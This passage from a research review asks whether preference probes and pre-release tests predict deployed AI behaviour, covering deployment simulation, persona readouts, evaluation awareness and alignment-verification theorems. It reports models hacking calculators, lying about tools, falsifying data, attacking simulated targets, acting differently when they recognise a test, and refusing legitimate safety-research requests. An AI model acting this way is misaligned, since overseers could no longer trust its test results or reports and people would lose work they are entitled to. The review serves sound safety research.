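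Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave about equal weight to their own and the other party's money in the choice tests, but their estimated weight on the partner's money, θ_a, was close to zero in every game. Suppose a token contributed in the last round costs the player 0.6 and gives the partner 0.8. Ignoring equality and the environment, a player with θ_a at 0.5 should contribute everything, because the partner gains more than the player loses, while a player with θ_a at zero should contribute nothing. The weights for the environment were also lower in the games than in the tests, in some cases close to zero.

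The researchers checked that this affected behaviour by using the test results to predict choices in the last round, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The models earned more for themselves than predicted in all nine combinations of model and game. The prediction combined all 15 instruments, so this result doesn't show that each instrument would fail on its own.

There are several possible explanations. The researchers suggest that a model may act selfishly when several objectives compete. It may also care less about the earnings of a partner it knows is following a script. The environmental benefits in the games were abstract units, whereas some of the tests offered recognisable causes, such as retiring carbon emission permits. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time.

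Behaviour in one game was a better guide to behaviour in another. For this comparison, Abels and colleagues instructed the models to follow 23 different sets of priorities. They then used the weights and decision habits estimated in one game, without adjusting them, to predict choices in a second. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as those for an ideal player that perfectly followed the instructions. The exceptions were Qwen in the common-pool game and Muse when the researchers used the common-pool game to predict choices in the public goods game. The collective-risk game gave the best predictions of the other two, perhaps because it shares features with both.

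The instructions were the same in every game, so they may account for much of this agreement. But the effect of an instruction could still vary considerably between games. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk game, 0.879 in the public goods game and 0.423 in the common-pool game.

### A readout that follows the character being played

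Instructions like these tell a model what to value, but they can also give it a character to play, called a persona. Most chatbots' default persona is a helpful assistant. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) investigated whether different personas in two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, use the same internal representation of their preferences.

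The researchers had the models choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and calculated a score for each task from the choices. They then trained a linear readout, a weighted sum of a model's activations after it had read a task, to predict that task's score. For tasks the readout had not seen, its predictions correlated with the measured scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 for tasks on topics left out of training. A similar readout trained on a separate model's representation of the task text did worse, so the result probably doesn't depend only on what the tasks were about.

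When the instructions included a sentence such as "you adore cheese", the readout predicted the resulting changes in the choice of related tasks with a correlation of about 0.95. In Gemma, the researchers could also control choices by adding the readout's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. The probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent, depending on which task's activations the direction was added to.

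Okcu and colleagues had much less success editing activations. Their edits produced the intended move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than edits in a random direction. They edited the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of a long passage of reasoning but left the text unchanged, so the model may have taken its conclusion from the earlier reasoning. Gilg and colleagues, by contrast, changed the representation of the options before the model chose.

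They then gave Gemma an "evil" persona, whose task scores correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (r = −0.146). The readout's predictions correlated positively with the evil persona's choices (r = +0.243). A readout that had learned only what the assistant likes should have predicted those choices no better than the assistant's scores did. The readout also rated harmless answers above harmful ones for the assistant and reversed that order for the evil persona, while a readout based only on the text did not reverse it. Across seven personas, a readout trained on any one persona predicted each of the others better than the training persona's own scores did.

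The model may have a shared mechanism for evaluating options, with likes and dislikes that vary by persona. The steering results support this interpretation, since the direction learned from the assistant also controlled the choices of the six other personas. On average, steering moved the probability of choosing a task from about 5 to about 95 per cent.

The other reading gives more weight to the persona. The evil persona ranked tasks differently from the assistant, and Gilg and colleagues found no sign of a common set of preferences behind all the personas. The sharing is also incomplete, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the evil persona's scores, and each readout was biased towards the persona it was trained on. The readout might even track how well a task fits the current instructions, but steering could make the model choose against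 its persona, which counts against that explanation.

The two readings are compatible, because a model could use much the same machinery to evaluate tasks for every character and still rate them differently depending on the character. For prediction, the character matters more than the shared machinery. The readout succeeded with a new persona because it used new activations, taken while the model was playing that persona. Although the readout works in several settings, an experimenter who used it only on the assistant would still have made the wrong forecast for the evil persona. To forecast choices in deployment from an earlier measurement, we would need to know whether the model will be playing the character we tested.

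## Language models before and after release

Checking whether a measurement predicts behaviour in deployment requires repeating it after release, as OpenAI has done for several of its chat models. OpenAI measured rates of misbehaviour, meaning the share of replies in which a model does something it shouldn't. The results are not evidence about action values, but they bear on how closely a test must resemble the real setting for its results to hold there, which is also the main uncertainty about preference probes.

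### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called deployment simulation, which requires a model already in use and a candidate to replace it.

1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a message from the user and discard the rest.
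2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A language model with fixed instructions labels each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that kind.
5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the candidate's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

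Experimenters designed most of the probe scenes in the earlier experiments, but here the scenes come from the target environment, or at least from the previous model's environment.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories it tracked, eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. The researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to the use of their data.

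They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One uses the last model's rate of misbehavior as the prediction for the new model. The other uses a set of prompts that OpenAI had collected from real conversations because they led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts cover only nine of the categories.

A rate measured on difficult prompts means little by itself. GPT-5.1 broke the rules in 15.9 per cent of the prompts about hate, but in only about 0.04 per cent of its real replies. To convert one rate into the other, the researchers fitted a separate line for each category to the results of three earlier models:

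$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

where x is the rate on difficult prompts and q is the rate in real use. The conversion can go badly wrong when a model does very well on the test. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent crime, so the formula put its real rate at 0.7 per 100,000 replies. It turned out to be 11.4, hardly lower than GPT-5.2's 13.2. The simulation had forecast 12.0.

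### Forecasting the direction of change

It is easiest to forecast whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, and the difficult prompts did so 54 per cent of the time. The simulation's figure fell to 84 per cent when Williams and colleagues included the categories that the difficult prompts don't cover.

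The first two percentages come from only 13 comparisons. The simulation was right in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in seven. The two methods gave different answers in five cases, all about extremism or violent crime. In the three extremism cases, neither the old model nor the new one gave any unsafe replies to the difficult prompts, and the researchers counted such ties as wrong answers. Without the extremism cases, the simulation would still look better, but by a much smaller margin, with nine out of ten right against seven.

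Where the real rate changed by a smaller factor, the simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and the difficult prompts were right in nine, about what guessing would achieve. Brown and Young left near-ties out of their maze results for a similar reason. But a developer can't tell before release which rates will change substantially, so the 92 per cent figure doesn't apply to a forecast it is about to publish.

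### Forecasting the rate

Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories and three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with the median error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

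A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. GPT-5.4's rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000, so any forecast that ranks the common kinds above the rare ones will correlate strongly with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

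Williams and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which scores each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases. For a forecast rate p and K cases among N replies, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big]$$

and a lower score is better. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, so there is no evidence of an improvement). The researchers explain that many rates hardly changed between the two models, while the simulation had errors of its own that affected even the stable categories. It won in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

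This score also gives most weight to the common kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.4 presented invented facts as true in 322 replies per 100,000. The simulation had forecast 127, while GPT-5.2's rate of 268 was closer. Without that category, the simulation would have had a better average score than a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2. The simulation did best on lying about tools, where it forecast 198 per 100,000 and the actual rate roughly tripled, from 65 to 207.

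The researchers registered predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The March predictions did not significantly beat either no change (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The final comparison with the difficult prompts gives p = 0.047, but the researchers corrected errors in it after seeing the outcomes, and they say it should not count as confirmation. OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" in its announcement without mentioning the revision.

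### The largest miss

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation also got the direction of change wrong, predicting a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about three.

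There were two possible causes. People might have talked to GPT-5.4 about different things than they had to GPT-5.2, or the simulated environment might have differed from the real one. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the openings of real conversations with GPT-5.4 as well as those with GPT-5.2. They measured the effect of the environment by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies in its own conversations with its real ones, and the effect of the conversations by comparing the two simulations.

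Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main fault was their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since addressed this. Web searches and other tools are harder to reproduce because their results depend on things outside the conversation that keep changing.

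Preference probes could contain the same kind of fault. A gridworld probe might have the right objects and still give a misleading result because a door works differently than in the target environment or a partner can't move. Running the agent in a copy of the target environment and comparing its behaviour with records from the original would expose such faults before anyone relied on the probe.

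The effect of changed conversations may not always be so small. All four models were closely related and used in the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn that a sudden change in what a model can do might make old conversations a poor guide. They also found that, in the median category, the real rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during that time. A forecast can therefore be wrong because the behaviour it was meant to predict has changed.

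Simulations can also miss rare behaviour. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, and OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

The automated audit did better with a new kind of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a simulation of that release that the researchers ran afterwards would have revealed it in advance. This is limited evidence that the audit would find other new misbehaviours, because it is only one success and the behaviour was fairly common.

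### Checks from outside OpenAI

OpenAI provided the models, the conversations and the grader, and its own researchers assessed the results. Using one grader for both samples is a particular weakness. If the grader misses half of the lies in both the simulation and real use, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are wrong. Outsiders can't repeat the study without OpenAI's private data, and independent replications of the forecasts are hard to find.

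OpenAI's researchers tested whether outsiders could use the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and predictions of which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9 per cent of the time. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that the errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected with tools and long tasks than in the rest. WildChat contains few conversations of that kind, so it provides little evidence of how models misuse tools. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had no more than two messages from the user.

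The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with real use, measuring how often a different model mentioned being tested in each. The rates were similar, except in a test of attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. The report does not check whether forecasts of misbehaviour came true.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness can break the link between test and deployment even if the test contains the right tasks. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate m₁ when it takes itself to be in a test and at rate m₀ otherwise, and that it takes itself to be in a test in a share a of cases. The experimenter then observes

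$$m = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0$$

A model might never misbehave when it suspects a test and misbehave 1 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises the test in 27 per cent of cases, the experimenter will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.73 per cent, which is too low but still useful. If it recognises the test in 99 per cent of cases, the experimenter will measure 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of the rate in deployment.

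Estimates of how often models recognise tests depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Williams and colleagues used three measures on GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether each finished transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model. The table compares real conversations with two groups of alignment tests, one for scheming and one for cheating on tasks.

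| Measure | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy calls it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The reasoning includes metagaming | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

None of these is the share a in the formula. The separate copy was asked to look for tests and often relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions, so its answers show only that the transcript contained enough information to identify a test. The original model may not have recognised the test while working. The written reasoning is more direct evidence, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple readouts of internal activations could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six open-weight models studied, but this doesn't show that the models use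 the distinction.

Deployment simulation came much closer to real use. The separate copy classified about 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations as tests. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

That advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76 per cent. OpenAI gives more weight to a different check, in which Sol tried to pick the real transcript out of a pair. It chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But Astra might be able to detect differences that Sol misses.

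### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Only acting on it makes m₁ differ from m₀, and the evidence that models do this is mixed. According to the review in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues found that similar changes had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who tested 25 models and found a compliance gap of more than 1 per cent in only five.

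*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because nothing it does in a simulation has real consequences. The external tests of Astra that OpenAI describes in the system card raise both possibilities.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a research task in which it could falsify data. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest setting. Apollo, which had only a few days for testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

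The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where it appeared to have internet access. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled this out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the Institute does not yet know how much this affected its behavior. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, these rates overstate the danger in real use.

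### Cues in the task and cues in the environment

An earlier case study by the same institute helps explain what makes a test recognisable. In *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. Another language model played the user and invented the output of the assistant's tools. To make this more convincing, the researchers copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

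The researchers distinguish between two reasons a model might suspect it is being tested. The environment can seem artificial, for example when a tool returns an implausible result. The task can also raise suspicion, because a request to weaken a model's instinct for self-preservation sounds like a test even if everything around it is real. To separate the two, the researchers took records of their colleagues' everyday use of Claude Code, summarised the tasks and had models carry out the same tasks in the simulated environment. They then showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test.

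| Simulated transcript | Compared with | Could models identify the simulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks | Real everyday use | Barely: the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance |
| Opportunities for sabotage | Real everyday use | Yes: every model tested rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like |

Models could hardly tell an artificial environment from a real one unless the task was also unusual. In those cases, their explanations often mentioned how sensitive the situation was. A more realistic environment therefore removes only part of the problem. The researchers think the rest may be unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks the tests cover.

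But a test can still be valid when the task itself makes the model suspicious. In the formula, the test gives the right rate as long as a is the same in testing and in deployment. If a company gives a model real tasks that are just as sensitive, the model may suspect a test there too and behave as it did in the simulation. That would no longer hold if such work became routine and the model learned to regard it as real.

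Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. Without written reasoning, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that the scenario might be a test in 12.7 per cent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 per cent. With written reasoning, the figures were 17.1 and 36.3 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that their scenarios could not rule out that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

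The researchers found that both models often refused to help with safety research, and they had some evidence of this from real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused when one of them asked it in an ordinary chat to format the text of the scenarios. On another occasion, both Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus model refused to help with a project to make models report that they were in deployment. Two incidents can't establish a rate, but they show that the models also refused such requests outside the simulation.

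### Probe features that affect simpler agents

A gridworld agent has no concept of a test, but its behaviour can still depend on features that only the probe contains. Leike and colleagues' agents, for instance, avoided the shortcut only under supervision. An agent that has learned among moving partners might also respond differently to a motionless one, because its network has never received such an input.

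Experimenters can look for this kind of dependence by changing one feature at a time. This is less reliable with a language model, because it has learned about evaluations from its training data. It can treat a detail as a sign of a test even though nobody rewarded or penalised it for doing so. If experimenters remove one detail, the model may respond to another. If the task itself reveals that it is a test, they can't remove that cue without also removing the behaviour they want to measure.

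The simpler kind of error also affects language models. In the forecasts for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the model would mention being tested in 2.7 replies per 100,000, close to the real rate of 2.2. By that measure, the model was not reacting to the simulation as a test, but the forecast for calculator hacking was still wrong by a factor of 21. The most likely explanation is that some part of the simulated software worked differently from ChatGPT's, and that the model responded to the difference much as a gridworld agent would respond to a wall in a new place.

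## What tests could settle the question

A tester who can build environments freely can learn far more than from one fixed scene. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under strong assumptions, an agent's behaviour in two environments can show that it will act well in infinitely many others. An agent acts well if its expected total reward, using rewards chosen by the tester, is within ε of the best possible from any starting state.

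### Two environments that stand in for the rest

The tester first rescales the rewards so that the worst state gives 0 per step and the best gives 1. In both test environments, every other state offers two actions. The agent can stay where it is, or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with probability α and to the worst with probability 1 − α. The two environments differ only in the odds. For a state with reward R(s), they are

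$$\alpha_{\text{low}} = R(s) - \frac{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha_{\text{high}} = R(s) + \frac{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}{2}$$

with any value below 0 or above 1 cut off at that limit. An agent that shares the tester's rewards stays in every state at the lower odds and gambles in every state at the higher odds.

Suppose that the agent receives a reward of 1 per step at A, 0.8 at B, and nothing in the worst state. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε at 1, the gamble at B succeeds 75 per cent of the time in one environment and 85 per cent in the other. An agent that stays at B when the odds are 75 per cent and gambles when they are 85 per cent must value B between 0.75 and 0.85 times as much as A. If it passes this test in every state, its rescaled rewards are all within 0.05 of the tester's. Brown and colleagues prove that it then loses at most 1, out of a possible total reward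 of 10, in any environment with the same states and rewards, wherever the actions lead.

The proof requires a rational agent, meaning one that acts optimally for some fixed reward function in every environment. The tester must also see the agent's whole policy, including its choices in states it would rarely reach. The tester must separately rule out an agent that values every state equally, because it could give all the right answers by luck.

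The two-environment test does not require the tester to know which features of a state the agent responds to, but another of the paper's results does. If the agent's reward is a weighted sum of features the tester knows, such as the colours of the cells, the tester can recover the weights from the agent's optimal action values and state values. This takes at most k(d + 1) readings, where k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. With three colours and no randomness, six readings are enough. But if the tester's list of features contains only colours and the agent seeks the left end of the corridor, the recovered weights will be wrong.

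A frozen network does not satisfy the rationality assumption. Its action values reflect the transitions it learned in training, so if the tester turned "left" into a gamble, the network would still assign it the value of a step to the left. The two-environment test suits an agent that can replan or relearn in each environment while keeping the same rewards.

Sampled actions are also weaker evidence than the whole policy. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of sampled actions can establish exact alignment. For example, an agent that makes a mistake in a particular state 1 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 checks there.

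Researchers compared ways of choosing which states to check in random gridworlds. Checking the states where the best action was much better than the average one required many redundant questions. Checking states along a few informative routes took fewer questions and was almost always accurate. An experimenter should therefore choose test states for what those states can distinguish, and not simply for a large gap between the best action and the average one.

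### Agents that differ only outside the test

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that a finite test of behaviour cannot identify an agent's goals if another possible agent behaves identically throughout the test but differently elsewhere. He also allows agents to respond to cues that they are being tested. The result follows almost immediately from the assumption that two agents can match on the test and differ elsewhere, so its practical importance depends on how often training produces such agents.

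To illustrate the argument, he simulated two hand-designed agents crossing a ten-by-ten grid with fatal lava. One always avoided the lava. The other took a risky shortcut when there were few guardrails. All 1,000 test layouts had guardrails, but in deployment guardrails were present only half the time. The failure rates below come from 100,000 episodes per agent and setting.

| Agent | Test | Deployment |
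|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

More episodes with guardrails would not have helped. Including layouts without them would have, and Santos-Grueiro's own mathematics shows why. If V is the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between testing and deployment, then

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z; \mathbf{R})}$$

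where I(Z; **R**) measures how much the agent's observations, Z, reveal about which setting it is in, **R**. When testing and deployment are equally likely, the presence or absence of guardrails carries about 0.22 units of information (nats), so the two failure rates could differ by at most 66 percentage points. They actually differed by 48. If half the test layouts had also lacked guardrails, this cue would have carried no information and could not have caused any difference.

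Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. The model did this perfectly on new prompts, but when he reworded the announcements, it gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and two thirds of its answers contained no valid label. So it is easy to deliberately train a model to behave differently when told it is being evaluated, although this one depended on the exact wording. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a model, but Leike and colleagues trained gridworld agents with an ordinary reward signal, and those agents did learn to behave differently when supervised.

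The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the agent. Brown and colleagues assume that a single reward function explains everything the agent does, so its choices in two environments limit what it can do in the others. Santos-Grueiro lets the agent do anything in situations the tester hasn't observed. He notes that his result does not contradict inverse reinforcement learning, which can identify rewards only under assumptions such as that the agent behaves optimally and that its behaviour doesn't depend on the test. We can measure whether a trained agent comes close to meeting those assumptions.

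### Training the agents

Suppose we train four groups of 50 DQN agents, whose action values we can read directly, in gridworlds with red and blue objects. A red object always gives a reward of 1, while a blue one gives 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 1.25, depending on the group. Agents within a group differ only in their random seed. In the group where both colours give a reward of 1, any lasting preference must come from the seed and the experience that followed from it.

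The four groups are necessary because we can't test whether a forecast distinguishes between agents if they all behave alike. If every agent had learned that red was worth more, we could score well by predicting "red" each time, without measuring anything about individual agents.

Every agent trains in the same 1,000 layouts, and we log all its decisions. A second batch could train in only 30. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) reports that agents trained on around 1,000 levels performed about as well in new levels as in their training levels. If preferences follow the same pattern, those measured in the test environment should predict behaviour elsewhere better for the first batch than for the second.

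Training this many small agents takes little compute. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) compared agents with and without memory at picking up a ball on a seven-by-seven grid. The 188 training runs and the re-evaluation of the agents took about 30 hours on one laptop processor.

### Changing one thing at a time

We start with red and blue at equal distances on opposite sides of a frozen agent, then repeat the measurement with one feature changed.

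| Feature | Example of a change | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Swap red and blue | A habit of going to one side |
| Distance | Move red from three steps away to five | Whether values fall as the discount factor implies |
| Colour | Use a slightly different red | How narrowly the preference depends on the training colour |
| Dynamics | Make one passage slippery | Whether the agent has learned what slippery floors do |
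| Other agents | Put a moving competitor near red | Whether the agent allows for losing the object |

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) gives a reason to change the test environment deliberately. It describes two agents trained in environments with random starting points and reward locations. Deliberate changes to the environment revealed differences in how the agents generalised, whereas an average test score could have hidden where each one failed.

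The forecasts must account for discounting when distances change. The change in dynamics needs particular care because, if the slippery floor looks like any other floor, a frozen network will output the same action values as before, even though the right choice may have changed.

Changing one feature at a time makes each effect easy to interpret but misses effects that depend on combinations of features. For example, an agent might ignore a competitor when red is close, but avoid red when the competitor is close and red is far away. Two versions of each of the five features make 32 combinations, and it is practical to measure them all because reading an agent's values takes one pass through its network per scene.

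### Fixing the forecasts in advance

Before looking at any results from the target environments, we write down a forecast for every agent and scene. It covers which object the agent will choose more often, how strong its preference will be compared with those of other agents in its group, and how often it will end up with each object. We also fix the rule for converting action values into forecasts, so that we can't adjust it later to fit the results.

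Reveron-Fonseca's procedure is a good model for such a test. He set aside 64 maps that no agent had encountered, chose them without running any agent on them, and committed to his analysis before opening the results. His software then prevented him from reopening the results with a different analysis.

We would compare the forecasts with behaviour in four settings.

1. In the training log, we select decisions where the agent could reach both objects, and compare them with the forecast from the nearest saved copy of the agent.
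2. In new layouts, the objects and rules stay the same but the walls and starting positions change.
3. In new tasks, the agent has to combine skills it learned separately, such as opening a door to reach one of the objects.
4. In the mock deployment, the agent acts in a larger world with moving partners, in scenes that the experimenters did not choose individually.

We could look for the kind of agent Santos-Grueiro describes by putting a coloured border around every probe and removing it from half of the mock deployment. If an agent's preference changes only when the border disappears, the border is probably the cause. The mock deployment is still a finite test, so it can't rule out a response to some cue that nobody thought to vary.

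Each new task needs several versions. Voelcker and colleagues, cited by Cherep and colleagues, found that two apparently equivalent versions of a task could change which learning algorithm did best. If we tested forecasts on only one version and they failed, we would not know whether the new task or some detail of its design was responsible.

### Counting agents, not episodes

We can learn a great deal about one agent from a thousand episodes, but very little about what its training usually produces. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likens the differences between agents trained by one algorithm to differences of nature and nurture. It also likens the reasons for repeating trials to those in animal-learning research. Our study therefore uses the trained agent as its unit of analysis.

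Suppose ten agents play 1,000 episodes each, and their true rates of choosing red have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Because there are only ten agents, the standard error of the average rate is about 6.3 points. Treating the 10,000 episodes as independent would give about 0.5 points, which would make the result look almost 13 times as precise as it is.

*Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) recommends reporting the performance of trained agents as a distribution rather than a single number. Preferences should be reported the same way, because an average near zero could come from 50 indifferent agents, or from 25 that strongly prefer one colour and 25 that strongly prefer the other.

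The number of agents also limits how precisely we can measure the correlation between probe and behaviour. If the correlation were 0.75, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found between two of their tests, 20 agents would give a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.90, and 50 agents would narrow it to about 0.60 to 0.85.

Testing more agents can't make up for testing them in too few scenes. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, the choice of 64 test maps alone added an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points either way to the memory-free agents' average success on new maps, and no number of extra seeds would have reduced it.

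Reducing a measurement to yes or no also loses information. Reveron-Fonseca found that about 11 pairs of agents were enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in final success. Detecting the same difference in the share of agents that passed a fixed threshold for having learned the task would have required 93 pairs. We should therefore record the size of each preference, not just its direction.

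### Splitting the differences

Generalizability theory, a statistical method from educational testing, divides the variation in a set of measurements among its sources. For agent a in environment e, the measured preference y is

$$y_{ae} = \mu + \text{agent}_a + \text{environment}_e + (\text{agent} \times \text{environment})_{ae} + \text{noise}$$

Here μ is the overall average. The agent term is how much more one agent generally prefers red than the others do, and the environment term is how much a scene shifts every agent's preference. The interaction is large when changing the scene affects agents differently.

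Suppose three agents have the following preferences for red, corrected for distance. Zero means no preference, and the noise is too small to matter.

| Agent | Fixed probe | New walls | Moving partners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three agents prefer red in every environment, so the probe predicts the direction of the preference correctly every time. But it doesn't reliably measure the strength of the preference, because the order of the agents reverses when their partners move. Of the total variation (the sum of squared differences from 0.5), 10 per cent comes from the agents, 10 per cent from the environments and 80 per cent from the interaction between the two.

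If we drop the column for moving partners, the interaction disappears and differences between agents account for 86 per cent of the variation. The new walls lowered every preference by 0.2 without changing their order. We therefore need to calculate how the variation splits for each kind of change, as well as for all of them together.

The split also shows how many scenes a useful measurement requires. The generalizability coefficient, G, is the share of the differences between agents' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the agents:

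$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{agent}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{agent}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{agent} \times \text{environment}}}{n_e} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_e n_r}}$$

where σ² stands for a variance, n_e is the number of scenes and n_r is the number of repeats in each. If the interaction variance is four times the agent variance and there is no noise, a single probe has a G of only 0.2, while an average over 16 scenes has a G of 0.8. The environment term drops out only if every agent faces the same scenes, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out.

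Hung (2026) applied this method to language models in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, with discouraging results. The study used five prompt formats to measure preferences about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory. It found that 87.6 per cent of the variation between models' preferences depended on the prompt format, and only 12.4 per cent was consistent across formats. In 95 per cent of simulations where format had no effect, the format-dependent share was below 36.5 per cent. The reliability coefficient was 0.348, and Hung estimates that raising it to 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

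The main analysis covered only five models, and the question formats may not all measure the same thing. In one format, the model chose between two outcomes. In another, it said how much of one outcome it would trade for another. Gridworld agents' preferences might be more consistent across settings, because changing the layout doesn't change the choice the agents face.

### Three simpler forecasts to beat

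A probe can predict behaviour well without being useful, because an easier method might predict it just as well. We would compare the probe's forecasts with three others.

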